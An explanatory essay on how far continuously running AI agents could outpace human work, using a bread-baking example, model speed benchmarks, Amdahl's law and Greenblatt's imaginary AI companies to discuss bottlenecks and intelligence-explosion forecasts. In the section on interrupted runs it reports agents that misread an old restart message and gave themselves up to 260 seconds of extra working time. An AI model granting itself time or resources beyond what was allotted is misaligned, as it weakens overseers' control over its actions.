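# Whether AI systems that run continuously could outpace human work and learning, and what slows them down

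## The claim and what it depends on

An AI system runs continuously when it works on a task day and night with no planned stop. This became practical for office and research work around 2025 and 2026, when developers connected large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude) to tools such as web browsers and let them work through a series of steps without a person prompting each one. Such a system needs no sleep, produces text faster than a person, and can be run in many copies at once. Some forecasters conclude that AI systems could do years of human work and learning in months or weeks. Others answer that experiments, trials, markets and human decisions would not speed up just because the AI works faster, so it would spend most of the time it saved waiting for them.

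Suppose a cook wants to develop a new bread. Each version needs an hour to decide what to change, twelve hours for the dough to rest overnight, and two hours to mix, bake and taste. The cook manages one version a day, so a recipe that needs ten versions takes ten days. How much sooner would the bread be ready if an AI system ran the project, with kitchen staff available at any hour?

### The working parts

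The AI systems in question are agents, which are language models that use tools and work in a loop. An agent takes in the situation, acts, checks the result and repeats until the task is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the usual tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition that an agent works with little or no human oversight, though in practice the amount of oversight varies.

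A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network, and all copies of a model share the same weights. Training sets these weights. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text for weeks or months, then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts the weights according to a score of the results. Training takes compute, the chips and supporting infrastructure that developers also need to run models and test new ideas.

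Context is the text a model has before it during a task. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) says that a model acts only on what is in this limited window. The model loses the contents afterwards unless someone has stored them. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) distinguishes stored notes from both the weights and the current context. For example, if an agent finds that extra salt slows the rise of dough, that finding may be kept in its context until the task ends, in a file that it can reopen next week, or, after further training, in the weights of every copy.

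Feedback delay is the time between an action and the evidence of whether it worked. For the bread it is more than twelve hours, from mixing the dough to tasting the loaf.

### The argument in steps

The claim that AI could compress years of work depends on three facts about machines and three assumptions about work.

1. An AI system can work at every hour of the day. This is a fact about machines. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, sets the machine's 24 hours against a person's eight, and an executive at the advertising agency Monks describes coding runs of 36 to 48 hours in Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*.
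2. It gets through text faster than a person. This too is a fact about machines, though the margin varies: *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) points to hardware and network speed as causes of a quick or slow response, alongside the way a system goes about a problem.
3. It can run in many copies. Again a fact about machines, with a price, since every copy uses compute. Operators can copy a system's memory state as well as its code, an advantage that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists under "lossless replication". A new copy can therefore start with whatever the old one had stored, while a new apprentice in the kitchen starts with very little.
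4. An hour of its work is worth about as much as an hour of a skilled person's work. This is an assumption, and it can fail in part without sinking the argument. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concedes that human researchers are stronger and AI researchers merely tireless; in its experiments, on training data and on the design of learning algorithms, quantity made up for the lower quality. That remedy works only where more of the same helps.
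5. Work and learning consist mainly of hours of thought. This is an assumption about work, and a heavy one. In the bread project thought takes up one hour in fifteen.
6. Copies can put in those hours side by side. Another assumption about work. A hundred copies can plan a hundred different breads tonight, but nobody can plan a sensible seventh version of one bread before tasting the sixth.
7. Therefore the same work and learning will take far less calendar time, which is the time on the clock from start to finish, waiting included.

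There is little disagreement about the facts about machines. People disagree about how good an AI system's work is per hour, how much of a given piece of work is thinking, and how many of its steps must be done in order. The answers vary by field. A software developer and someone who grows cell cultures may expect the same agent to have opposite effects on their schedules, and both may be right.

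### More output, an earlier finish, earlier learning

People who argue about "speed" often mean different things, such as how much AI produces per day, how soon it finishes a given project, or how soon it learns from what happened. Any one of these can improve without the others.

Output per day is the easiest to raise and to measure. An agent could write several hundred plausible bread recipes overnight. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, research staff in mid-August 2026 logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday, according to figures that Tunguz cites. This does not show that research went three times as fast. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objects that the figure measures how long agents ran, not whether their experiments succeeded or any model improved. OpenAI itself warned, in a remark that Tunguz quotes,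 that overall progress would probably lag behind these measures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) treats the inputs, process and outputs of research separately, and agent hours belong with the inputs.

If the AI system decides what to change a hundred times faster than the cook, the hour of deciding shrinks to 36 seconds, and a version that took fifteen hours now takes about fourteen. With staff in the kitchen through the night, ten versions back to back take just under six calendar days instead of ten. Nearly all of that saving comes from working through the night, since ten versions back to back would take six and a quarter days even at the cook's thinking speed. The faster thinking saves only about ten hours over the whole project. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the general rule. Parallel copies help when the versions do not depend on each other. For example,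 if the cook only wants to know which of ten flours works best, ten doughs can rest on the same night.

How soon an agent learns depends on when the evidence arrives and whether the agent retains it. However many copies plan the next loaf, none has any evidence about tonight's dough until someone bakes it. Karthik Senthil, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the optimistic claim that if mastering a skill takes 10,000 hours of practice, an agent practising around the clock would get there in about 1.15 years, provided it can retain what it learns. A person working forty hours a week would need nearly five. For bread, though, counting hours overstates the agent's advantage. At fourteen hours a loaf, 10,000 hours of unbroken practice yield about 710 loaves, each building on the last. A human baker who makes one test loaf every working day for those five years gets through 1,250, because the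 dough rests while the baker sleeps and so uses up no practice time. The agent still learns faster per year, but by roughly two and a half times rather than more than four. If it loses its notes when its context ends, it won't have accumulated 10,000 hours of useful practice.

### Amodei's "powerful AI" and its limits

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, is the best-known attempt to quantify what such AI systems could do and identify what would slow them down. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use every channel open to a remote worker, and can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment. He expects that the compute used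 to train it could run millions of instances, working separately or together, and that each could absorb information and produce actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei took the speed from the systems of the day, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to slow this down and better chips to speed it up, and he judged that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. The range therefore describes reading and writing rather than finished projects, and the definition includes the caveat that the physical world, or other software, may hold such a system back. He repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he imagines a country that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. In the same sentence he describes AI systems as operating hundreds of times faster than people, so the ten is best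 read as an illustration.

Amodei rejects the view that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time however intelligent the builder is. He finds it just as implausible that real-world data or social factors already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems that a large group of very able people would solve much faster. Borrowing from economics, he proposes asking how much extra intelligence adds to a given task and what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so extra pilots add little once it has run out of planes.

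Amodei lists five limiting factors. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own rate, hardware and communication with people also take time, and scientists must often run experiments in sequence because each builds on the last. A project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no intelligence can reduce. The overnight rest of the dough is a limit of this kind. The second factor is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a cook with a newly milled flour is in a similar position until somebody has baked with it. The third is intrinsic complexity, by which Amodei means chaotic systems, where small errors grow so quickly that a huge increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly. This is a bigger problem for weather forecasters than for bakers.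 The fourth is constraints from humans, which include the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. A cook might similarly have to wait for a tasting panel that meets on Fridays. The fifth is physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, computation needs a minimum of energy for each bit it erases, and heat takes time to reach the middle of a loaf.

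Amodei adds in a footnote that the physical world will also set how fast an AI system learns, whether within its context or through training.

Most of the limits can loosen over time, because intelligence can be applied to removing them. Researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, build a larger particle accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but expects that it can eventually be used to get around all of them except physical laws. He bases his forecast for biology on this pattern. The cook could similarly try a warmer room and more yeast, which might cut the dough's rest to a few hours if the flavour survives. But checking the flavour means baking the quick dough beside the slow one for several nights, so the cook still has to work at the old pace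 while testing the shortcut.

### The main camps

The broadest claims are about AI research itself, where much of the work is digital. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI systems that build their own successors could compress years of AI advances into months or less, although diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation and slow processes such as long training runs all slow this down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases a similar argument on its estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort.

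Some readers of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* on the discussion site GreaterWrong think he treats the limits on AI as too firm. One doubts that anyone can be confident that a bottleneck can't be avoided once AI puts more intellectual labour into a problem than civilisation has ever put into one.

Economists who study bottlenecks treat labour, compute and data as inputs that may depend on each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how a shortage of any one of them can limit what the others contribute.

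*Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) treats human judgement as a permanent part of AI-driven science, on the grounds that experiments return sparse, noisy and often contradictory signals.

Some critics reject the starting point. Programmable Mutter's *the engineer as magus*, for example, argues that Amodei mistakes artifice for intelligence when he treats genius as a flow that can be turned on like a tap.

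## How many human working hours fit into a machine's day

The bread project gained little from faster thinking because only one hour in fifteen went into thought. An AI system's advantage could be far larger in a job that is nearly all thought. People usually estimate this advantage by multiplying three numbers: how many more hours the machine works than a person, how fast a single copy completes steps that must be done in order (its serial speed), and how many copies run at once.

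A hundred copies of an agent that runs around the clock at ten times human speed would have a nominal advantage of 3 × 10 × 100, or 3,000, over one person working an eight-hour day. Together they would put in 24,000 human working hours each calendar day, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year twelve years. Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at ten times human speed would put in 120,000 working years a day.

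The advantage is nominal because it leaves out waiting and any difference in the quality of the work. Multiplying the three numbers also assumes they are independent, but two of them are not.

### Three times the hours, or four

A machine that runs continuously works 24 hours a day, three times an employee's eight. Over a week it works 168 hours to the employee's 40, or 4.2 times as many, because the employee has the weekend off. Over a year, if the employee takes two weeks' holiday, it works 8,760 hours to the employee's 2,000, or about 4.4 times as many.

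The number of working hours an agent can fit in depends on when the work starts and when somebody needs the result. An agent that gets a job at five in the afternoon and runs until nine the next morning works for 16 hours, or two working days. If it starts at five on a Friday and runs until nine on Monday morning, it works for 64 hours, or eight working days, and the person who set the task loses no working time.

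An AI system's extra working hours are easy to count twice, because an estimate of its speed may already include them. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), a thought experiment about an AI company with automated researchers, assumes that each of them works at 50 times human speed. According to a footnote, the 50 already includes a factor of 3 for working day and night. The remaining factor of about 17 comes partly from better coordination and from sharing work with weaker models that finish the easy tasks sooner. Multiplying the 50 by 3 again would wrongly give 150.

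Senthil's 10,000 hours of practice would take a person about five years at 2,000 hours a year, and an agent that never stops about 417 days. At ten times human speed, the agent would finish in about 42 days. A hundred such copies running in parallel would reach the same total in ten hours, but each would have only the equivalent of 100 hours of practice, and a hundred people with 100 hours each at the piano do not together have the skill of a concert pianist.

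These figures measure hours, not learning. Because dough has to rest, the agent can make only about 70 loaves one after another in those 42 days, while a human baker who makes one every working day makes 30. The agent therefore gets more than forty times as many hours of practice as the baker but makes only a little over twice as many loaves.

### The speed of a single copy

Language models produce text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes output speeds in comparisons such as *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* and *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Kimi K3*, all from September 2026. The table compares some of these speeds with rough averages for people.

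| | Tokens per second | Words per minute (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| A person typing | | 50 |
| A person speaking | | 150 |
| A person reading silently | | 240 |
| Kimi K3 (low effort) | 45 | 2,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 52 | 2,300 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 67 | 3,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (maximum effort) | 79 | 3,600 |
| GLM-5.2 (without reasoning) | 141 | 6,300 |

Excluding GLM-5.2, which in this setting answers without working through the problem first, the models write 40 to 70 times as fast as a person types, 13 to 24 times as fast as a person speaks, and 8 to 15 times as fast as a person reads. Amodei's range of 10 to 100 is therefore about right for text, and a model's place in that range depends largely on the human activity used for comparison. Comparing a model's writing speed with a person's reading speed is slightly unfair to the model, because models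 read much faster than they write.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that, across many activities, people turn information into behaviour at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. One of their examples is a skilled typist who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. GPT-6 Astra generates 52 tokens a second, at about four characters a token, so by the same calculation it produces roughly 200 bits a second, 20 times as much as the typist.

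Critics of the estimate think it leaves out most of what a brain does. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who study how the brain controls movement, replied in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that keeping a body upright and moving takes a great deal of processing that involves no conscious choice. Their objection matters less for desk work, such as drafting a contract, than for physical work, such as judging dough by its feel.

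Office work poses a different difficulty, because bits per second measure how fast decisions come out, not how much thought went into them. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then picks one of thirty legal moves has expressed about five bits. In the same time, GPT-6 Astra could write some 60,000 tokens, the equivalent of half a novel, and still advance the game by only one move, as the person did.

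### Why tokens per second mislead

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user has to wait. GPT-6 Astra writes at almost the same speed at every effort setting, from 46 tokens a second at the lowest to 52 at the highest. But Artificial Analysis found that the answer begins after about three seconds at the lowest setting and nearly six minutes at the highest. The longer reasoning raises the model's score on the company's index of ten tests from 46 to 53.

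Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produces tokens about 50% faster than GPT-6 Astra, but it uses more than four times as many per task (118,000 against 27,000) and scores lower. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on Astra's release that Claude Fable 5.1 ties with Astra on the index, using 78,000 tokens per task. Fable produces tokens almost 30% faster than Astra, but dividing tokens by speed suggests it would still take about twice as long per task.

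Ruby on Rails (2026), the web framework project, timed whole runs of 17 models on 21 tasks, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 tied for first place with 58 successful runs each, but the median run took 5.4 minutes for Fable and 9.7 for Opus. Their output speeds differ much less, at 66 tokens a second for Fable and 57 for Opus, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*.

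A model can also save time by doing less. On a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task (one round of acting and looking at the result), while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. Astra also scored lower than Sol on the test. Artificial Analysis, which reports both findings, doesn't claim that one caused the other, but fewer turns leave fewer chances to notice a mistake. Some of the extra turns that slower models take probably repeat work needlessly and some are probably checks, but measuring time alone doesn't distinguish the two.

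Artificial Analysis has changed how it ranks models for speed. One edition of its *LLM Leaderboard* listed output speed in tokens per second, with Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 at the top, though neither was among the most capable models. A more recent edition lists minutes per task instead. By that measure, GPT-6 Luna at low effort, the quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, takes 0.6 minutes. On harder tasks, drawn from simulated office projects with thousands of files, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Claude Opus 5 averaged between 25.7 and 36.2 minutes at its three highest effort settings. Half an hour could be extremely fast for such a task, but we would need to know how long a person takes on the same task to say how fast.

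Minutes per task are more informative than tokens per second, but they leave out the time an agent spends waiting for tools. The *Comparison of Models* calculates them by dividing the number of tokens by the model's output speed. If a programming agent writes a 1,000-token correction in 20 seconds and then runs automatic checks for four minutes, a model that writes twice as fast would save ten seconds out of four minutes and 20 seconds.

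The calculation should therefore use a serial speed equal to the time a skilled person needs for a task divided by the time the agent needs to do it equally well, with waiting time included. This ratio will vary by task, and for some tasks it will be below one.

### A few fast copies or many slow ones

A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and with a large model this can take longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore serve many users in one batch, so that the chips fetch the weights once and use them to compute everyone's next token. Larger batches make each token cheaper, but every step takes longer, so each user's text arrives more slowly.

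Suppose a group of chips can serve 100 users at 50 tokens a second each, for a total of 5,000 tokens a second. If the provider instead serves 20 users at 125 tokens a second, each user gets text two and a half times as fast, but the chips produce only 2,500 tokens a second. The provider must then charge twice as much per token to bring in the same revenue.

These figures are invented, but actual prices follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode that runs at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026). For the previous version, Opus 4.8, Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens at standard speed and $50 in a fast mode that was up to 2.5 times as fast. In the fast mode of OpenAI's programming tool Codex, GPT-5.5 ran 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the price, so a customer with a fixed budget who switched to that mode would get 40%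 as much text.

That can be worth buying when an engineer is waiting at the screen, but it makes little sense for a job that isn't due until morning.

A provider can also shorten the wait by spreading one model over more chips, but only up to a point. Each token depends on the ones before it, and the chips have to exchange results at every step, so a thousand chips cannot generate one paragraph a thousand times as fast as one chip. Adding copies is much easier, because a second group of chips can run a second copy without slowing the first.

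*Slow corporations* estimates the tradeoff between the speed and number of AI researchers at a hypothetical future company. Running one researcher at 50 times human speed takes about ten H100s, which are Nvidia chips built for AI work. Running one at human speed takes a fifth of a chip. Ten chips can therefore run one fast researcher or 50 slow ones, and either way they provide 50 human working hours every hour. The calculation deliberately ignores the efficiency gained by running slowly, so in practice the 50 slow researchers would get more done in total. They would be well suited to searching 50 separate archives, while a proof in which every line builds on the last would be better left to the fast researcher.

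A fixed stock of chips can therefore be used either to run more copies or to run each copy faster. Multiplying the speed of the fastest mode by the number of copies that could run in the mode needing the fewest chips per copy counts the same chips twice. In the example at the start of this section, an operator with enough chips for a hundred copies at ten times human speed might instead run a thousand at human speed or, if the hardware allowed it, ten at a hundred times human speed. The nominal total would stay at roughly 3,000 in each case.

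The total can still be very large. In an example from *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the chips used for a training run could carry out 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one trip through the model's network and ordinarily yields one token. By comparison, according to the talk, only hundreds of people were then advancing the most capable systems at AI companies.

It also warns that an early human-level system might need perhaps a thousand passes to do work that a human researcher does quickly. If a thousand passes replace one second of a researcher's work, the chips do the work of 40,000 researchers rather than 40 million. A copy that writes 52 tokens a second would then take about 19 seconds to do what the person does in one. The company would have more workers than any laboratory, but each would be slower than the person it replaced. It could make rapid progress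 on problems that divide into many parts, but one good mathematician might beat it on a problem that does not.

### What interrupts a continuous run

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) reported how long agents worked in five research runs. The research agent used OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. It had to choose a question about a societal problem that it could study with open data, run the experiments on a laptop and write a paper. A second model criticised the agent's five best ideas before the agent chose one. A third reran the finished study and reviewed the draft, which the agent then revised. No person gave any research advice.

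The agents took between 6.5 and 11.7 active hours to produce a first draft. They also spent time stopped, because their subscription capped how much they could use the model in a given period. The quickest run took 7 hours and 26 minutes in total, including 59 minutes of these stops. The slowest took 18 hours, including 6.3 hours waiting for the allowance to renew.

The five runs took about 63 hours in total to reach their drafts, and the agents were stopped for 22% of that time. At this rate, an agent would have under 19 active hours in a day, and the factor of 3 for hours would fall to 2.3. Five runs on one subscription are too few to establish a general figure, and the share of time lost ranged from 13% to 35%. Customers who pay for every token can usually buy more use than a subscription includes, so paying more can reduce the loss. Agent swarms at Purdue University also mostly waited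 for usage caps, so the problem isn't limited to one laptop in Japan.

The stops would have lasted longer if a person had needed to restart the research agent. Fujimura had a separate agent do this with a standard message, 12 times after usage limits and twice when the provider lacked capacity. If an agent reaches its limit at 2 a.m. and could start again at 4 a.m., but has to wait for someone to arrive at 9 a.m., it loses seven hours instead of two.

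Restarting also caused small errors. In three runs, after the software shortened the agent's conversation to save context space, the agent mistook a restart message it had already handled for a new one and gave itself up to 260 seconds of extra time. That hardly matters in a twelve-hour run, but mistaking an old instruction to order materials or delete files for a new one would be much more serious.

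All five runs ended with a finished paper. Two other AI models reviewed the papers and judged most of them good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference. They gave the papers low marks for novelty. No human reviewers took part, and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the report on the study from its records, with Fujimura reviewing the text. The runs show that an agent can keep a research project going for most of a day, but no human researcher was timed doing the same five studies, so we don't know how many hours the work would have taken a person.

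Even the active hours were not all spent thinking, because they included time spent waiting for experimental results. The agents could run two experiments at a time, each for up to half an hour. The rules also partly determined how long the runs lasted. Fujimura allowed twelve active hours for a draft, and two of the agents finished with less than twenty minutes left, while another left five and a half hours unused. In the first of the 13 trial runs before the study, the agent had three hours and no guidance on what to investigate. It chose a classical problem in probability, solved it, and stopped after about 12 minutes.

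## Why the slowest step sets the pace

A hundred agents with a nominal 3,000-fold advantage over one office worker will not finish a job 3,000 times sooner if part of the job is waiting. Computer engineers met the same problem in the 1960s, when some hoped to speed up programs by joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that the part of a program that must run in order would limit the gain, however many processors shared the rest.

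### Amdahl's law

For a project, Amdahl's law takes this form:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's original calendar time taken up by work that gets faster, s is how many times faster that work gets, and S is the speed-up for the whole project, the old duration divided by the new one. If a project takes 100 days and thinking takes up 90 of them, p is 0.9. An agent that thinks 50 times as fast (s = 50) cuts those 90 days to 1.8, but the other ten days stay the same. The project now takes 11.8 days, so S is about 8.5.

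| Share of time that gets faster (p) | Overall speed-up if s = 10 | If s = 50 | If s has no limit | Share of the new duration spent waiting (s = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 34 | 100 | 34% |

For the 100-day project, even an infinitely fast agent would raise the overall speedup only from 8.5 times to 10. Halving the ten-day wait would do more, cutting the project to 6.8 days, a speedup of nearly 15 times.

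p should be measured as a share of calendar time, which includes the nights when a project stands still because the only person who can continue it is asleep. In the bread project, thought takes one of the 15 hours of work on each version, which would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 1.07. But the cook makes only one version a day, so nothing happens for the other nine hours. An agent with kitchen staff on call removes those hours too, which raises p to 10/24 and the limit to about 1.7.

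### When the process itself changes

Amdahl's law is accurate only if people keep doing the job the same way. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three physics simulations that Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories ran on a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to be done one step at a time. Amdahl's law predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 times for that work, but the team reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

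Gustafson explained that, outside academic research, hardly anybody uses a thousand processors to rerun an old problem. Engineers choose a finer grid, or simulate more steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. Loading the program takes no longer than before, so it becomes a smaller share of a larger job. He calculated the speedup by comparing the run time with the time a single processor would have needed for the larger job. The engineers got a far more detailed answer in the same time, rather than the old answer a thousand times sooner. An AI company that gives its faster agents a more ambitious project may likewise have a better product on the same date.

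Redesigning the project can also shorten it, if extra thinking can replace some of the waiting. Suppose the agent plans five different loaves for each night instead of one, and finds the recipe after four rounds instead of ten. At 14 hours a round, that takes 56 hours, while the cook would need 150 hours to work through ten rounds without a break. The project goes 2.7 times as fast, although the formula with the old p gave a limit of 1.07. The redesign uses twice as many loaves, and nobody can be sure in advance that four rounds will be enough.

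Redesign doesn't always help. If agents write reports in minutes but a person has to read each one before the next step, unread reports may pile up, and the review, which the agents cannot speed up, may take longer than it used to.

### Faster workers and more workers

The s in the formula can come from a faster worker or from more workers, but extra workers help only when tasks can be done at the same time. Take a project of 100 tasks, each a day's work for one person. If no task depends on another, a hundred copies of an agent working at human speed finish in a day. If each task needs the result of the one before, the hundred copies take 100 days, as long as a single copy would. If the tasks come in 20 rounds of five, and each round depends on the one before, five copies finish in 20 days and the other 95 are idle. A single worker ten times as fast as a person needs ten days in all three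 cases.

Copies can shorten a chain of steps a little by working ahead. If a test has three possible results, three copies can each prepare the next step for one of them while the test is still running. The work required grows quickly, because a chain of ten such tests has 59,049 possible sequences of results.

Most real projects lie between a chain of steps that must be done in order and a pile of separate tasks. Economists often describe them with a parallelization exponent. The pace of progress is proportional to the number of workers raised to this exponent, which is 1 if every extra worker helps as much as the last and 0 if extra workers don't help. With an exponent of 0.4, doubling the staff raises the pace by about a third, and 50 times the staff raises it not quite fivefold. Going ten times as fast would take 316 times the staff. In a discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition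 pump for AI R&D automation*, its main author, Ryan Greenblatt, used 0.4 because it was about the harshest parallelization penalty he had heard of. He thought it came from studies of software engineering.

The loss comes partly from coordination and partly from repetition. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a thousand AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other's work because their weights are identical, but they can also share what they know more fully than people can. The exponent could therefore be higher or lower for agents than for people.

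Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that speed is generally worth more than numbers. Time as an economic resource, he says, is the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity.

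One of Yudkowsky's examples is Intel, which spent about 17% of its sales on research and development. The company could have doubled its research staff, with some strain, to try to bring out new chips twice as fast, but it didn't. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its largest gains from discoveries that could only follow the current ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested another explanation, that Intel may have been waiting for other people's discoveries.

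Another example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest member could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and because most of the voters were not strong players, whereas copies of a chess program would all play equally well. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *New report*, the post that announced the paper, thought that a team's output grows almost in proportion to its size up to five people, and that the returns fall off badly at a hundred or more.

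Yudkowsky's broadest claim is that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He thinks the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had many more scientists. He admits that this is an outsider's impression of most of the fields involved. His favoured explanations are faults in how people organise science, which AI systems might not share. If those explanations are right, the poor record of large human teams is weaker evidence about how well a large number of AI copies would work together.

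A faster mind may still have to wait for other things. Yudkowsky remarks that doubling every astronomer's thinking speed would only make them more frustrated by the wait for telescope time, whereas pure mathematicians are limited almost entirely by their own thinking. For fields in between, he proposes checking whether laboratories run at night. If a laboratory closes when its researchers go home, he reasons, their thinking must limit it more than its instruments do, because an expensive telescope is never left idle. This test works for an unused microscope but not for cells in an incubator, which keep growing after everyone has left. Large AI developers run their chips through the night, so by Yudkowsky's test AI research is closer to astronomy than to mathematics.

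### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations* (2025), written with help from the forecaster Eli Lifland, Greenblatt tries to estimate how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did all of it. He compares three imaginary AI companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
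| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired quickly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Each company has the same total compute, equal to about 10 million chips running for a year. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which 200,000 AI researchers work at 50 times human speed.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. It has a fifth as many staff as NormalCorp, they have a fiftieth of the time, and none is outstanding. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so by symmetry it should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is about 20 times.

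The factor of 20 applies to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same chips. Overall AI progress also depends on how many chips and how much data a company has. The factor still matters for forecasts. Greenblatt wrote in the discussion that a factor above 15 would make a "software intelligence explosion" likely, in which AI systems improve their own software in a rapidly accelerating loop.

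A 20-fold speedup is small compared with the nominal advantage of 2,500 (50 for speed times 50 for the number of researchers), but it still leaves very little room for waiting. At 20 times the pace, a year of algorithmic progress takes about 18 days. If the researchers think 50 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that at most 11 of those days can be waiting that they cannot shorten. If the extra staff speed up the rest of the work by another factor of five, the limit rises to 17 days. A year's research with a month of such waiting would go about ten times as fast from faster thinking alone, and between 11 and 12 times as fast with the extra staff. AutomatedCorp could redesign its experiments to reduce the waiting, but training a single large model in this field can take months.

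### Is the comparison symmetrical?

Greenblatt concedes that the gains from scaling up may not match the losses from scaling down. Extra staff help less as a team grows, so he multiplied AutomatedCorp's staff by 50 but divided SlowCorp's by only 5. Multiplying staff by 50 with an exponent of 0.3 has about the same effect as multiplying it by 5 with an exponent of 0.7, roughly a factor of three. He also concedes that a week is awkwardly short for people, who need time to get started, and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead. A few outstanding researchers may matter more than the typical ones, and SlowCorp loses them while AutomatedCorp gains many more. The loss could easily hurt more than the gain helps.

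A more serious worry is that NormalCorp may already have a sensible balance of staff and chips. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the water would harvest far less, but a hundred times the water wouldn't help much because land would still be limited. Greenblatt doubts that AI research works this way, since the compute behind it had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without researchers becoming useless.

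Greenblatt then imagines aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times as slowly, and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. Our speed would compare to theirs as AutomatedCorp's compares to ours. The aliens could also argue that other limits would keep faster thinking from helping much, and they would be wrong. Greenblatt says we should expect the step from our speed to AutomatedCorp's to have much the same effect as the step from theirs to ours, unless we have particular evidence that the benefits run out at about human speed.

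SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher, and both it and the aliens would struggle to think of enough experiments to keep their chips busy. Researchers at AI companies today want more chips than they have. This suggests that compute limits us more than it would limit the aliens, so our next step up should bring less than theirs did, though it is hard to say how much less.

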